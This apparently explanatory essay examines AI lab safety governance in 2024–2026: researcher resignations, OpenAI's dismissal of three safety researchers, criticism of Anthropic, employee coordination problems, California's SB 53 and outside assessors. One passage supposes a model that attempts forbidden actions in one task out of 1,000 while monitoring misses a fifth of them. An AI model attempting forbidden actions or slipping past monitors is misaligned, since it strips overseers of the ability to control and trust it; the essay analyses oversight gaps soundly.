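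In August 2024, Kokotajlo told Fortune that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over which research on AGI's risks was considered appropriate to publish. He described a "chilling effect" on people who tried to publish such research. He also suspected that others had left because, like him, they thought OpenAI was close to AGI but not ready for it, though he could not speak for all of them. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

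### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Anthropic had fewer public departures of this kind. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led its Safeguards Research team, resigned with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes him as having "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", but he did not name any decision that Anthropic had got wrong.

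Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September attracted far more attention. Coxon had spent three years doing research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), he said that OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake for civilisation, while Anthropic's understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as responsible.

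Coxon's case against Anthropic was mostly a prediction. He had worked there for four months and told Axios that he had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). He expected that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pressing on. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he told WIRED that Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI.

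Anthropic answered a somewhat different charge. In City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, a spokesperson said that the company had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry and had always been open about the risks. The company pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its scaling policy. These statements are compatible with what Coxon had said about the company's present conduct. On the race itself, the spokesperson said that the industry should find a lawful, verifiable way to jointly pace the release of powerful models. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also said shortly before that it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

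Two Anthropic team leaders backed parts of Coxon's account. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He also stressed that the risk from current models was low. Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Their posts are some evidence that Anthropic's staff can speak freely, though a well-known team leader risks less by speaking than a new engineer.

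Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested. He could have waited for the money and then resigned, so leaving when he did was a costly signal that he meant what he said. He could still be wrong in his prediction about whether Anthropic will give in to pressure.

ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the companies as treating his posted warning as an opportunity to present themselves as cautious leaders when they needed new capital. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI said it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, objected instead that talk of extinction draws attention away from present dangers, such as the use of AI to kill people in war. A mission about the fate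 of humanity can therefore also influence which harms a company counts as safety problems.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. The three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, published an open letter a week later. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) lists the Safety and Security Committee and a Mission Advisory Council among the bodies they addressed.

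Their account begins with the attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. He replied that "talking to METR" was his job, and said nobody had given him more detail. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems easy to monitor. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety above its "near-term interests" as a corporation.

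OpenAI said an investigation found that the three safety researchers it dismissed had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It added that its work was impossible without "a high degree of trust". This makes confidentiality a condition of the mission. There is a reasonable case for that, because leaked secrets could help criminals steal or misuse a dangerous model, and competitors might stop sharing information with a laboratory whose staff leak it.

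Both accounts could be partly true. Balesni might have broken a rule while trying to make AI safer, and OpenAI might have enforced it more strictly because his work was inconvenient. An outsider judging the researchers' conduct would need to know what each of them shared, what the policy allowed and whether METR had agreed to keep the material secret. To judge OpenAI's motive, it would help to know how the company had treated employees who shared similar material while promoting a product. OpenAI has not published this information, possibly for good reasons such as the researchers' privacy, but its Safety and Security Committee could examine the records without making them public.

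The dismissals affect other staff whatever OpenAI's motive was. Suppose a researcher thinks that each file she sends to an evaluator carries a 2% chance of dismissal, because she doesn't know exactly what the three did wrong. If she sends 50 files a year, she would estimate her chance of keeping her job through the year at 36%. She will probably stop sending files unless a lawyer approves each one. The dismissed researchers warned of this kind of caution, writing that former colleagues had become afraid to work as they had before. Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them, it could reduce the damage by publishing examples of what its staff may tell an evaluator.

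*OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) argues that for now AI laboratories alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. METR's report is a partial exception, since an outside body wrote it. But OpenAI chose to invite METR, and then dismissed an employee over his dealings with it.

### Is Anthropic a "safety company"?

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 brought a broader argument about whether it deserved its reputation. *The MisAnthropic Statement* said that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and accused it of a reckless attempt to amass power "in the name of the greater good". Its signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the AI researcher Judea Pearl and Oliver Hart, one of the economists who had described amoral drift.

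The signatories had little else in common. Nate Soares runs an institute that expects superintelligence to kill everyone, while Guillaume Verdon helped to found a movement that wants to speed technology up. Some signatories run or helped to found other AI companies. A group this varied is unlikely to share one ideological reason for disliking Anthropic, but its members are also not all making the same argument.

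The statement mixes claims about conduct, which outsiders can check, with claims about motive, which they mostly cannot.

| Claim | What outsiders can check | What they have to infer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first" | Its prospectus, its spending on faster AI research and its training delays | Whether it would slow down if its rivals did |
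| It uses "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public | It does emphasise safety to all three | Whether it would do so if there were nothing to gain |
| It has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" | It removed the promise to stop training and published its reasons | Whether those were its real reasons |
| It "lobbied for self-serving regulation" | The wording of its draft bill | Whether it chose the wording to protect its own releases |

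Anthropic did weaken its pledges, but "quietly" is an unfair description of its best-known change. Stelling and colleagues cite that change as one that came with an explanation. They contrast it with changes at companies such as xAI, which replaced a commitment to outside testing of its safeguards with a much looser one and gave no clear justification.

The verdict that Anthropic is not "safe" depends on what the company is compared with. Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark signed the statement, yet their Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic the highest grade in its December 2025 index, a C+. The two positions are compatible, because a company can be the most careful in its industry and still take risks that no government would accept from an airline.

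Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, made a harsher claim in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, telling Nolan (2026) that many researchers he knew believed Anthropic was "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Adler has a professional interest in the subject, having co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies. His claim could be true even if Anthropic is not careless. If Anthropic has a 50% chance of building superintelligence first and a 10% chance of disaster if it does, it contributes five percentage points of risk. A rival with a 10% chance of being first and a 30% chance of disaster contributes three. Anthropic is then more likely to cause a catastrophe, even though its rival would be three times as likely to cause one if it built superintelligence first.

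Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says that Anthropic has focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from current systems since its first safety policy. Criminals have already used Claude to commit fraud and to steal data from the Mexican government. Khlaaf's criticism and Adler's would lead to different remedies, since a company could spend much more on preventing fraud without making superintelligence any safer.

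At Anthropic, the strain comes partly from growth. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture. Most of its early staff came from the AI safety community, but it now has more than 5,000 employees. If a company doubles in size every year, at least half its staff joined within the past year. Newcomers learn what matters mainly by watching which projects get resources and promotions, rather than from what the founders say.

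Five anonymous accounts cannot establish how common this view is among thousands of people. Anthropic did not deny to Nolan that its culture had changed. A spokesperson restated its race to the top and said it still aimed to build AI that would "put safety and humans at the center". That is an intention, whereas the former employees were describing how people behave at work. Anthropic could answer them better by publishing the results of an anonymous survey asking whether staff had held back a safety concern, and why.

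### Can responsible people make up an irresponsible company?

Coxon's account raises the possibility that a company full of conscientious people can still act recklessly. One version of the argument is that shareholders can lose no more than they invested, so a global catastrophe would cost them the same amount of money as bankruptcy. A company that followed its financial interests would therefore accept some risk of catastrophe to avoid bankruptcy, even if every employee would rather it went bankrupt.

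Employees might not prevent this, because it is hard for them to act together. Imagine that 100 engineers all want to delay a release and that any 30 of them could stop it by refusing to work. An engineer who refuses alone loses her job and delays the release by a day. She will refuse only if she expects 29 others to join her, and she may never find out that they agree.

The danger may also be invisible to any single team. Suppose one team finds that a model attempts something forbidden in one task out of 1,000, and another finds that the monitoring system misses a fifth of such attempts. A third team expects customers to give the model ten million tasks a day. Each figure might seem tolerable, but together they imply 2,000 undetected attempts a day. Nobody has lied or been careless, but nobody will know the total unless someone is responsible for combining the figures.

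This can happen without anyone planning it. Hiring for "culture fit" can favour people who do not make trouble, and worried staff can leave even when no manager wants them to. Competition between companies adds to the pressure. *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, and faster development pushes companies to loosen them further.

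AI employees have shown that they can coordinate, but neither of two large examples shows that they could block a profitable release. Within days of Altman's removal, more than 700 people at OpenAI signed the letter demanding his return, but they were defending their chief executive and had jobs waiting at Microsoft. More than 1,300 people across the industry signed the July 2026 statement on pacing AI, which asked only for tools that would make a slowdown possible.

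A stronger answer is that many employees support the risks their company takes. Someone who accepts the argument for taking part may think that a bankrupt Anthropic would leave the field to less careful companies. In that case the company is acting on its employees' judgement, and the important question is whether that judgement is right. Marks said that both commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors keep companies building, so both explanations may apply within one company. He also said that senior staff worry most. If he is right, the people with the most power to slow down already know the danger, which counts against the idea that ignorant leaders are overruling informed employees.

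Many employees may treat the work as a job and have no firm view of where the industry is going, so no one would need to silence them. People at most companies have no such view, and Coxon said something similar about OpenAI.

The argument that a company's structure overrides its staff can't be tested if any lack of evidence is taken as a sign of some subtler mechanism. It needs a prediction that could fail. An anonymous survey before each major release could ask staff whether they would delay it. If most regularly said yes and the company regularly released on time anyway, the structure would be overriding them. If most said no, critics would have to direct their objections at the staff as well.

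### Whistleblower law and outside assessors

Whistleblower law can protect an objector without anyone deciding who is more faithful to the mission. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. It also bans contracts that prevent such reports. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what they are doing about the report.

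SB 53 would have helped more in some of the disputes since 2024 than in others. It would probably have invalidated parts of OpenAI's exit agreements. Leike complained about how OpenAI allocated its chips, which is legal and might not have amounted to a specific danger. Coxon had no breach to report. The three dismissed researchers may have the most relevant case, but the law protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, not to private evaluators such as METR. It also covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the most serious risks, so an engineer on another team who noticed a problem by accident might not be protected.

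Fines are a weaker protection. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can owe up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. That maximum was less than 40 minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its February 2026 rate. A company could also reduce its exposure to fines by making fewer commitments in its framework.

Outside assessors who work inside a company can notice problems that never become a formal complaint. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) argues that third parties can check a company's claims and protect it against blind spots. Assessors working inside the company could do more, because they would see training as well as finished models. They could also combine figures held by separate teams and hear from engineers who do not trust their managers. Anthropic has promised such assessors permanent access, and the dismissed researchers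 urged OpenAI to keep its own promise to admit them.

The early results are mixed. METR has questioned Anthropic's method in a risk report while agreeing with its conclusion, and its report on Hugging Face gave the public an account of the incident written by someone other than OpenAI. Both cases suggest that outsiders can do useful work when a company cooperates, but neither shows that they can hold back a release. The Hugging Face investigation also ended with a dispute over what employees may tell the investigators. Companies still decide which outsiders get access. City AM cites a Financial Times report that Britain's AI Security Institute did not get access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although the government said the two were still working closely together.

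Assessors would be more independent if the law guaranteed their access, allowed them to publish without the company's approval and protected employees who spoke to them. AI companies do not publish a record of safety objections, but these assessors could keep one. For each objection, they would note who had the power to act on it, what that person decided and whether the objector was still at the company a year later. They could publish the totals without revealing how any model works. If 40 people objected in one year and 15 of them had left by the next, compared with one in ten of their colleagues, the company would need to explain the difference, however sincerely its managers believed in the mission.
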